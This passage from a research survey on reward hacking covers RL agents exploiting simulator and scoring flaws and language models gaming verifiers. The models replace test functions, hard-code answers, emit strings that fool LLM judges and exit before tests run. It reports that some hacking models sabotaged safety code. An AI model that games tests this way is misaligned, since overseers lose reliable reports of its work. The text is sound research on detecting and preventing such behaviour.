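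Developers usually handle sparse rewards by adding intermediate ones, such as a reward for moving the arm closer to the shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues note that adding them is a common cause of reward hacking. An exploit that needs a long sequence of actions is as hard to find as a solution of the same length. Intermediate rewards make both easier to reach and can themselves be exploited.

### Hide-and-seek

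Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with boxes and ramps that they can move and lock in place. At each time step, hiders earn +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earn the opposite. For the first 40% of an episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. Agents are not directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

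The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Ten million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last strategy.

At 380 million episodes, the seekers began to surf on boxes. A seeker moved a box next to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator lets an agent push itself in any direction even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moves the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

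Box surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator rather than the scoring, since the seekers do see the hiders. It resembles a reward exploit in that the developers never intended it and training reinforced it because it earned reward.

Box surfing became a visible strategy after 380 million episodes, but that count doesn't measure how rare it was at the start. Surfing had little use until the hiders began locking the ramps, at around 110 million episodes, so the wait was closer to 270 million. By then the seekers could already move boxes and climb ramps, because both skills had been useful earlier. An agent acting at random would have been very unlikely to complete the whole sequence. Some seeker may also have surfed once by accident long before the strategy became visible.

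Baker and colleagues averaged three runs, and they give this count only for box surfing. They also mention hiders who ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes, and agents that exploited small errors in the physics. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists more examples from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders used the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upwards. Packt Hub says the hiders' endless running was rare and occurred without an explicit penalty for leaving the area. The published version has one, −10 for going too far outside.

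The researchers also varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update, and measured how long agents took to learn ramp defence, a legitimate strategy that emerged long before box surfing. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps, this took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours, compared with 110 million episodes in their account of the stages. Larger batches needed fewer updates and less time, but the number of episodes hardly changed for batches of 32,000 or more. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, agents never learned ramp defence within the allotted number of episodes.

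For batches of 32,000 or more, total experience predicted the outcome better than the number of updates. In the simple model of the previous section, spreading more rollouts over more tasks in each step leaves the number of steps to onset unchanged and multiplies the total number of rollouts. Here the number of steps fell and the total number of rollouts stayed about the same. The main obstacle may have been noise in each update, which would also explain why small batches failed. The comparison ends before the exploit appears, so it doesn't show how batch size affects box surfing.

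The variety of arenas also mattered. With the batch size held constant, all six stages emerged when walls were placed at random. Without walls, only four or two stages emerged, depending on how much else varied, so box surfing never appeared.

In another version of the game, where seekers collect food and hiders try to protect it, a small change in reward greatly affected how many samples the hiders needed to find an unplanned strategy. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers can't move, and box them in. In that run, hiders were penalised for standing too close to the walls, but only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the behaviour emerged after 35 billion samples. With the penalty in force throughout, it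 took 140 billion, and the hiders used a box to push the seekers.

### A bug in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to change their colour while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with evolution strategies, which explore by changing the network rather than individual actions. In each iteration, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's parameters, and let each copy play one game. It then moved the original network's parameters towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

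The weights depend only on rank, so a huge score from a bug counts no more than a narrow lead, as with GRPO's normalised advantage. By the paper's formula, the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight. If only one copy finds the bug, it is still averaged with 49 others.

In one case, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to almost a million before the time limit.

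Three runs used this algorithm, each training for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors. The final networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games. Only the first average is high enough to include games that exploited the bug, so one run in three found it. Three runs with a related algorithm from OpenAI averaged at most 12,775 points. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%.

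The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games that began with different numbers of idle steps. It had learned a sequence that triggered the bug only from some starting positions, so its average score of 263,242 is not representative of any single game.

None of the six runs averaged more than 8,275 after the first hour, so the one run that found the bug began exploiting it consistently only later. The paper describes a second odd solution on Q\*bert, in which the agent lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. The agent loses a life, but the enemy's death earns enough points to win a life back, and the agent repeats the cycle. This breaks no rule of the game, so it is a clearer example of a scoring flaw than the blinking platforms.

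### Flaws in Montezuma's Revenge

Salimans and Chen's agent learned from one recorded game that scored 71,500, and it reached 74,500. It took a route that was partly absent from the recording, using a key that it had already taken and that reappeared after enough time had passed. The paper describes this as a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about, but the documentation of the project's code, *atari reset*, describes it as a flaw in the emulator. A count of exploits therefore depends on how such events are classified.

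The run took 128 graphics processors two weeks, which was too much computation for Salimans and Chen to repeat often enough to measure how consistent the results were. OpenAI's 2018 blog post on the same work, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, reports that results varied substantially between runs and that some runs failed to converge.

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues ran Go-Explore's exploration phase 100 times on Montezuma's Revenge, for 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 runs finished the first level. That level ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing until the game moves the player to the next level. A specific sequence of actions triggers a bug, known as the treasure room curse, that keeps the player in the room. In 51 of the 57 runs, the highest-scoring sequence of actions used this bug.

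Ecoffet and colleagues report that standard methods without a novelty reward scored 2,500 or lower and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames, 18 times as many as one Go-Explore run. These methods couldn't find the bug because they never reached the treasure room. Once Go-Explore got there, it usually found the bug, so reaching the room was the harder part.

Go-Explore also separates discovery from reinforcement. Its exploration phase stores sequences of actions without training a policy, and a second phase trains a network on the best of them. The search found the curse exploit in at least half the runs, but before training began, the researchers removed every sequence that used it.

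A second version of Go-Explore received the player's position, the room and the level number. It finished the first level after 58 million frames on average, compared with 640 million for the successful runs of the first version. It also spent less time on the bug, and so gained fewer points from it, because it prioritized exploring from the highest level reached so far.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another flaw in the same game, found by a tree search. If the player jumps from a rope onto a platform guarded by a skull while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, as it did for Salimans and Chen's agent, so the player can fetch it and repeat the exploit indefinitely. Neither the scoring bug nor the key's return would be worth much alone. To prevent the exploit, the researchers replace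 any search branch that triggers the bug with a copy of the best valid one.

### Longer training and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the most systematic of these experiments. Their four environments were a traffic simulator in which the agent controls some of the cars, a model of a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulator of blood glucose in a patient with diabetes. For each, they wrote a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and one or more flawed proxies, nine in all. They trained agents on the proxies and measured both the proxy and true rewards.

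Pan and colleagues define an agent's capability as the range of policies it can effectively search, and they varied it in four ways. In five of nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward.

| What they varied | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | all nine proxies | rose | fell in five cases, suddenly in four |
| Training steps | Riverraid | rose | rose at first, then fell |
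| Precision of actions | traffic | about the same | fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID-19 | about the same | fell slightly |

The clearest sudden drop involves cars merging onto a motorway. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks let the car they control merge, which slows the others a little. Above a certain size, the networks stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the motorway then keep their speed, which raises the average, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

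Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. The horizontal axis is the number of parameters, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and each network is a separate training run. A sudden drop therefore means that somewhat larger networks learn a different policy, not that a policy changed suddenly during training. The drops don't show whether any one run would give a warning.

Sampling also seems unlikely to have kept the small networks from hacking. Stopping a car doesn't require a rare sequence of actions, so the small networks probably tried it too. They may have been unable to represent a policy that stops the car in the right situations, or their training may have settled on merging first. The reported results don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only the final policies and not how often each behaviour appeared during training.

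Of the four factors Pan and colleagues varied, training time is the closest to rollout volume, and they varied it in only one case, the game Riverraid. The true reward there was for staying alive and moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising at the expense of the true reward. Pan and colleagues list what appears to be the same proxy as harmless when they made the network larger, so longer training did damage that larger networks did not.

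This decline looks more like a gradually growing bias than the discovery of a rare trick, since slightly jerkier flight earns slightly more reward from the start. More samples may have mattered less than more updates in the same direction. In a second Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents discovered a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock runs. This is a discrete exploit, but Pan and colleagues don't say how many agents found it or after how much training.

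They also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, using 30 rollouts from a network less than 1% of the way through training and 30 from a trained one. The correlation was positive in most cases where hacking occurred, though lower after training. A positive correlation early in training therefore doesn't rule out hacking later.

### What the cases can show about volume

These experiments show that agents with no prior knowledge can find flaws nobody planted, sometimes only after hundreds of millions of episodes. To estimate how the chance of finding a bug grows with the number of episodes, we also need to know how many runs failed to find it, but most papers describe a bug because an agent happened to find it. If fifty teams each trained an agent with a 2% chance of finding a bug, on average one team would find it and could publish the result, and the rest would have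 no reason to mention it. Unusually, Chrabaszcz and colleagues include a table that allows a partial count. Across eight games with three runs each, they describe one such bug, found in one of the 24 runs.

Longer training also adds samples and updates together, and it changes the policy in ways that bring different exploits within reach, as when ramp defence made box surfing worthwhile. Baker and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes separates the effect of samples from that of updates, but only for a legitimate strategy, not an exploit.

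A cleaner test would plant a flaw of known rarity in a simulator and change only the number of episodes per update. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) plants flaws by adding false rewards to tasks in which three simulated bodies learn to reach or run, and to several small grid worlds. In one grid world, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but pressing a certain cell gives a spurious 5 points and pushes the box down. The paper compares learning algorithms over ten seeds each and does not test different amounts of experience. Deng and colleagues vary only the number of rollouts, but in language models.

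## Exploit discovery in language models

Before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining on a huge body of text and code has made some of a language model's actions likely and others very unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, shifts these probabilities, and the prompt shifts them again for each task. An exploit's starting probability therefore depends mostly on how familiar the exploit is and how strongly the prompt suggests it, and much less on the number of possible actions.

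### Starting probabilities in practice

A model can exploit the `run_tests()` loophole by writing its own version of the function, which takes about ten tokens at minimum. Random sampling from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token line about once in $10^{50}$ tries. *Steering RL Training* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, used this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers before training, or about 1 in 1,100. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it.

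Each of these runs had 200 steps of 256 rollouts. In every run observed, the model discovered the loophole and began hacking after about 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate of 0.09%, that many steps would contain only 18 to 23 attempts. By the formula for spreading time, each attempt raised the exploit's log-odds by about 0.05, the value assumed in the earlier examples. The gain per working hack was probably larger, because the starting rate includes failed attempts.

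Other models start from very different rates. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied nearly the same loophole in Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step. If "a large fraction" means a tenth or more, the rate was at least a hundred times that of Qwen3-4B, although the prompts may also have differed.

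Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured a much lower rate. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 answers (about 1 in 9,200) matched at least one of 14 such patterns. A control run of 76,800 rollouts against an easily fooled judge contained five such answers, and the model never learned to exploit the judge. At a gain of 0.05 per find, even a single exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 9,200 would need about 184,000 rollouts to spread.

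Models also differ in which exploits they try. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text games and gave twelve models a mock file system to explore. In some two-player games, one file leaked the opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 read it in 60% of its trajectories, each of which covered three consecutive games, while five models never read it. One of those five, OpenAI's o3, opened a hidden solution file in 29% of its single-player trajectories, compared with 10% for GLM-5.1. The samples are small, so a model with zero reads in 40 trajectories could still have a true rate of up to 7%.

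These comparisons don't show why models differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer an effect of model size from hacking rates across models. It treats the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero as suggestive, whereas Thaman, who measured it, calls it strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues compared initial policies and found that a higher starting rate doesn't guarantee an earlier onset.

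### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of prior exposure by changing what a model has seen and keeping the rest of its training the same. The task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the function that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can earn full reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or making the checking function always return True. A separate exact check, not used in training, shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

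Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone, for roughly 120,000 to 160,000 rollouts each. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack.

They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They kept every answer that passed the returned checking function, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and those cheating answers, which also passed, made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples. The table shows the result for five of the six models that had not hacked before.

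| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | After fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no hacking | over 96% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | no hacking | over 96% in the final test |
| Qwen3-4B | no hacking | below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no hacking | below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no hacking | near zero |

All of these models still had hacking rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. Rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million look the same on a plot, but at 256 rollouts per step, the first produces a hack about every four steps and the second about every 3,900.

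A control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the best evidence that the cheating examples caused the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition.

Another experiment varied the share of hacks among 2,000 fine-tuning examples for three small models. The models began hacking sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share, even 5%, which is 100 hacks. The same model had stayed below 20% after training on nearly twice as many hacks among 15,599 examples. The share of hacks may therefore matter more than their number, although the larger dataset also contained far more honest solutions.

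Fine-tuning may also affect which exploit a model finds. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on o4-mini's answers, almost always replaced the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. For one puzzle with a target of 57, it reached 175 and then set the target to 175. These are different models, so the fine-tuning data may not fully explain why their exploits differed.

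Learning to hack the puzzle also made models cheat more often on ordinary programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and had another model judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. For Qwen3-8B, the share judged to be cheating was 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 0.04 in the original model to 0.41. On HumanEval, the models hard-coded test answers instead of replacing the checker as they had on the puzzle. Training on one loophole can therefore raise the starting probability of a different exploit in another environment.

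### Two exploits in one run

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits by fine-tuning their model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with strings that fool judges. Each of the 14 patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting models. Exploitation then began in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Patterns with larger shares tended to become the dominant exploit, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

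A pattern can be exploited only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the model produced each pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 runs. The acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited pattern in six runs, and the production rate alone did so in two. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, each chosen to have the higher value on one of the rates, the pattern with the higher product was exploited first every time. Auditing a verifier without sampling from the model can therefore misidentify the flaw that will be exploited first.

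The first exploit to spread does not always last. In four of those six runs, one pattern spread first because the model produced it often, although the judge accepted the other more readily. In three of these, the second pattern began to spread rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

The group comparison explains the reversal. Early in training, most rollouts fail, so any accepted pattern scores well above its group's average, and the more frequent pattern receives more total reward. Once the first exploit fills most of the group, its score largely determines the average. Another pattern can then score above average only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still produces it. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the better pattern, so the first exploit remained the most common.

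### Models that already have the recipe

Researchers can also describe the exploits to the model directly, so that it doesn't have to discover them. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. They mainly wanted to learn what else such a model would do. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that had learned to hack went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users.

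In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used three hacks: exiting the program before any test runs, returning an object that compares as equal to everything, and altering the test software's report. They told the models about the hacks through hints in the system prompt, about 70,000 synthetic documents such as news articles and blog posts, or both.

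With hints, every model learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tested, even though the prompt told it not to use the hacks. This resembles Prime Intellect's finding that an instruction to avoid metals made a model write "silver" sooner. With documents alone, both open Olmo 3 models learned to hack, but GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, two open models from OpenAI, did not. With both documents and hints, all four models learned to hack.

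Tests before reinforcement learning showed that the documents had taught the models about the hacks but had largely not made them more likely to use the hacks, except with mild encouragement. To get hacking from the documents alone, Golechha and colleagues also had to raise the group size and loosen the upper clipping limit. Because they changed both, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

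Training documents that describe reward hacks may have more effect if they also make the hacks seem acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, then applied reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model learned to hack faster and more reliably than the original, and nearly all of its runs were hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The 103 coding problems had deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions earned little reward and a single hack could earn far more than the other attempts in its group. Jose and Stastny attribute the speed to both the factual knowledge in the documents and their favourable framing, but their experiment did not separate the two effects.

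### When hacking does not emerge

EleutherAI built a library of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and one secure verifier checks the answers properly. The easiest exploit only requires a particular string in a comment. A harder one alters the inputs from which the verifier computes the expected answers. Each problem description includes a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, that in principle lets a model work out the exploit.

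In its failed runs on Qwen3 8B and 14B, EleutherAI tried single answers, several turns with feedback on the first attempt, and different exploit mixes and training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits, and EleutherAI rejected that prompt as too unlike ordinary training. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

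Qwen3-4B's rapid discovery of the `run_tests()` loophole shows that the Qwen3 family can learn to hack without being told to. A difference between the environments may explain much of the contrast with EleutherAI's results. In *Steering RL Training*, one exploit worked on every problem, so each discovery could make the same behaviour more likely on all the others. In EleutherAI's library, an even split would give each kind of exploit about 29 problems, or one in 26. If the model tried both equally often, an exploit limited to those problems would earn reward only a twenty-sixth as often as one that worked everywhere, unless success with one kind made the model more likely to try others.

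EleutherAI's explanation is that Qwen3 models generalise poorly in this respect. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen3 32B fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly able to find exploits, but Qwen3 32B was much less inclined to use them unprompted. The link to the failed runs remains speculative, because those runs used smaller Qwen3 models that had not been fine-tuned on exploits.

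GPT-OSS is not generally more prone to hacking, since it was the family that did not hack after training on Golechha and colleagues' documents. Those documents mostly describe hacks, while EleutherAI trained on working examples, which show the model what to write. Golechha and colleagues also started from OpenAI's finished GPT-OSS models but from Olmo checkpoints that had not yet been post-trained, so earlier training could explain part of the difference between the two families.

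EleutherAI later found that importance sampling measured an exploit's probability poorly early in training, so it is hard to tell whether the exploits were simply too rare in the failed runs.

### Failed attempts

A model can try to cheat many times before it discovers an exploit that works. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the models trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems with the same reward that Deng and colleagues used. Training went through three phases:

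1. For about the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the test function, but most of the new tests contained checks that the model's own solution failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This version soon dominated.

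The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models. It shows why the rate of attempts can be a misleading starting probability. The chance of discovery in one rollout is

$$P(\text{working exploit}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{works}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

If 20% of rollouts rewrite the tests and 1 in 200 of those rewrites works, the exploit's starting probability is 1 in 1,000. Training responds to the average result of these rewrites, so it can make them rarer even while a few succeed. The successful ones still get a large advantage, and later updates can favour the features that distinguish them from the failures.

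Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like, which helped them find a better hack. A simpler explanation, which also fits, is that print-based rewrites were present at a low rate from the start and became slightly more common each time one earned full reward, until they were visible around step 25. Telling these explanations apart would require counting print-based rewrites separately during the first 25 steps.

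In the experiments, models returned to hacking sooner when they earned less reward honestly. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, did return. Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase for both models. The group formula predicts this, because the hack has less competition when there are fewer honest successes.

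Attempts can also become more common when none of the reinforced ones exploits the flaw. In one experiment in *Steering RL Training*, a perfect detector removed every successful hack from the updates. The trained models still hacked on 0.9% of test problems, compared with about 0% before training, and attempts to replace the test function kept increasing during training. A rollout that solves the problem and also writes its own `run_tests()` is not a hack under the detector's definition, so it keeps its full reward. The update then reinforces the unnecessary function along with the correct solution. As a result, the model may be much more likely than at the start to write the function by the time it also gets the solution wrong.

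### Discovery inside one rollout

In the cases described so far, a discovery in one rollout affects later rollouts only through an update to the model's parameters. When a single rollout contains many attempts, the model can also discover an exploit and reuse it before any update, because its earlier attempts remain in its context (the text it can see).

Roth and colleagues tested this with Wordle, a game where the player guesses a hidden word. A file in the mock file system contained the answer. Each trajectory had ten consecutive games, and the model could see all the earlier ones. Three models hacked in this setting: gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro. They often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it again.

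The effect can be large even if discovery is rare. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding the file in each game and always uses it afterwards. Over ten games, the chance of finding it at least once is 40%, the same as in ten separate games, but the expected number of hacked games is 2.4, compared with 0.5 if every game starts afresh. Roth and colleagues ran 20 trajectories per model, too few to measure the chance of discovery per game precisely, and did not change the models' parameters.

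If a developer trained on such trajectories, the model would have more chances to find an exploit than there are rollouts. A rollout of ten games gives the model ten tries, and an exploit found late could still earn reward in the remaining games. The reward might then reinforce the search that led to the file as well as the decision to open it. A second try doesn't guarantee discovery, though, as EleutherAI's multi-turn runs show.

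In separate single-game tests, most models hacked more often as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Instructions forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Task difficulty and prompt wording can therefore change an exploit's starting probability without any change to the model.

### Language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds

In some environments, a capable model uses the exploit first and rarely behaves as intended. The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid games from 2017 that separate the reward an agent receives from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these games into text and gave them to language models without explaining the goal.

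In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps around a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. After step 36 of one episode, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly, and it continued even after a description of the oscillation appeared in its reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.4, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini.

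Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of 4. Before training, all four scored near the minimum, without the gap between reward and hidden score that appeared later. In Boat Race, the trained models settled on the two-cell loop. The larger two reached a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure caused by competence. The model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it never samples the better policy. A prompt encouraging exploration delayed the exploit in another game, Absent Supervisor, but did not prevent it. Finer-grained credit for individual steps and a longer history did not help. A small entropy bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

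The reward probably explains part of the result. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned a reward of only 24, barely more than the loop earned. Even if a trained model had sampled a complete lap, GRPO might have given the lap little or no advantage over the loop. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut through a penalised square earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away, although it lowers the hidden score. More exploration would help only where the intended behaviour earns more reward than the exploit.

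### Compared with agents that start from nothing

For an agent that acts at random, the probability of finding an exploit falls exponentially with the number of choices the exploit requires. A language model's choices, however, depend heavily on its earlier ones. Once it has written the first few tokens of a replacement test function, most of the rest follows with high probability, so a long exploit can be nearly as likely as its opening. The hardest step is often starting on an unusual approach, and fine-tuning data and prompts have the most effect on that step.

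Pretraining can make discovery much faster. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests after roughly 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts, whereas the hide-and-seek agents took 380 million episodes to develop box surfing. The tasks are too different for the ratio of these numbers to measure the value of pretraining, but choosing tokens at random would not have produced a working test function in either number of tries.

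Pretraining should help less with flaws unlike anything in the training text. The blinking platforms in Q\*bert came from a sequence of jumps that Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, and a language model playing sensibly might try that sequence less often than a random agent. Some exploits also require skill. Even after fine-tuning on examples and with a prompt to look for exploits, the models in EleutherAI's test missed about two thirds of the new kinds of exploits.

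Small changes before training can matter more than large changes in rollout volume. With ten times as many episodes, a random agent can open only a slightly longer combination lock. In *Countdown-Code*, about 190 cheating examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate from almost zero to 96% with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

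## Experiments on rollout numbers and attempts to predict onset

In the simple model, larger groups reach onset in fewer steps but use more rollouts, and a rare exploit takes far longer to spread than to first appear. Testing this takes a lot of compute, because every data point is a whole training run and runs with identical settings reach onset at different times. Deng and colleagues gathered the largest set of such runs and used it to build the SimHack simulator. The set contains 325 runs, with about 75,000 training steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts in total, and took roughly 9,000 GPU-hours.

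### The SimHack runs

The runs train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the model can overwrite `run_tests()`. In the other 20, ten seeds for each model size, the loophole is that the verifier accepts code that passes only the example tests in the prompt. Deng and colleagues tested 33 combinations of starting model, prompt order and training settings, which they call recipes. Some recipes raise the group size from 16 to 32 or 64, which increases rollouts per step from 256 to 512 or 1,024.

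A model's hacking rate before training did not determine how quickly it reached onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer, and some that hardly hacked got there quickly. Two features of the setup may partly explain this. The detector also flags failed attempts to cheat, so two models with the same hacking rate can differ in how often the loophole earns them reward. The rate also does not reflect which prompts the hacks occur on, and a hack matters most on prompts that the model never solves.

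Prompt order strongly affected when hacking took over. Deng and colleagues measured how often the starting model solved and hacked each problem, then made three orders that put the easiest, the most hack-prone or the least hack-prone problems first. They compared these and a random order with four orders that they designed by hand and picked because SimHack forecast a late onset. In real training runs, the four designed orders reached onset 96.6% later on average than the other four, or after nearly twice as many steps. In the simple model, cutting the group size from 64 to 16 has about the same effect.

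The designed orders also raised accuracy by 4.7% in relative terms, measured before onset and counting only correct solutions without hacks. Some of that gain may come from the extra steps of honest training that a later onset allows.

### Steps or rollouts

Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can make onset earlier, but faster discovery probably explains little of this effect for the overwriting loophole. According to *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B tries this loophole in about 1 in 1,100 answers before training. That works out to about one attempt every four steps at 256 rollouts per step, and about one every step at 1,024. Groups of 64 therefore bring the first attempt forward by only about three steps, although the first attempt that works may take longer. Any larger gain must come from reinforcement.

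Deng and colleagues count onset in training steps, so an earlier onset does not necessarily mean fewer rollouts. Suppose that groups of 16 reach onset at step 100, after 25,600 rollouts. Groups of 64 use four times as many rollouts per step, so they would have to reach onset by step 25 to use no more rollouts in total. In the simple model they would reach it at about step 49, after about 50,000 rollouts, because the expected push grows only with the square root of the group size.

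In that model, larger groups never reach onset in fewer rollouts than smaller ones. At best they need the same number, when a single discovery is enough for the exploit to take over at once and onset depends only on when the first discovery occurs. Effects outside the model could change this. For example, a larger group averages out more of the noise in each update, and AdamW rescales the gradients.

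The recipes that Deng and colleagues describe individually don't settle how group size affects onset either. The recipes with 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt share a prompt order and a learning rate, but none of the six recipes with 16 rollouts matches them in both. Different random orders can shift onset, so a comparison with those six mixes the effect of group size with the effects of order or learning rate. Other recipes in the collection may include a 16-rollout recipe that matches in both.

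### How the simulator works

SimHack replaces the language model with a table that stores, for each training prompt, the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack, or neither. Simulated training changes these probabilities step by step, using rules that Deng and colleagues fit to a few real runs, called reference runs.

The starting probabilities come from the untrained target model, which answers each prompt 1,024 times for the overwriting loophole. The simulator converts them into log-odds relative to the "neither" category and keeps these fixed. It tracks only $\Delta$, the change in log-odds that training has caused for each prompt and each of the two behaviours, correct and hack.

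1. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step and draws the outcomes of their rollouts at random from the current probabilities.
2. It gives each rollout $r$ an advantage $a_r$, computed from the group's average and spread as in GRPO.
3. It adds up the effect of all these rollouts on every prompt in the training set, including prompts outside the current batch.
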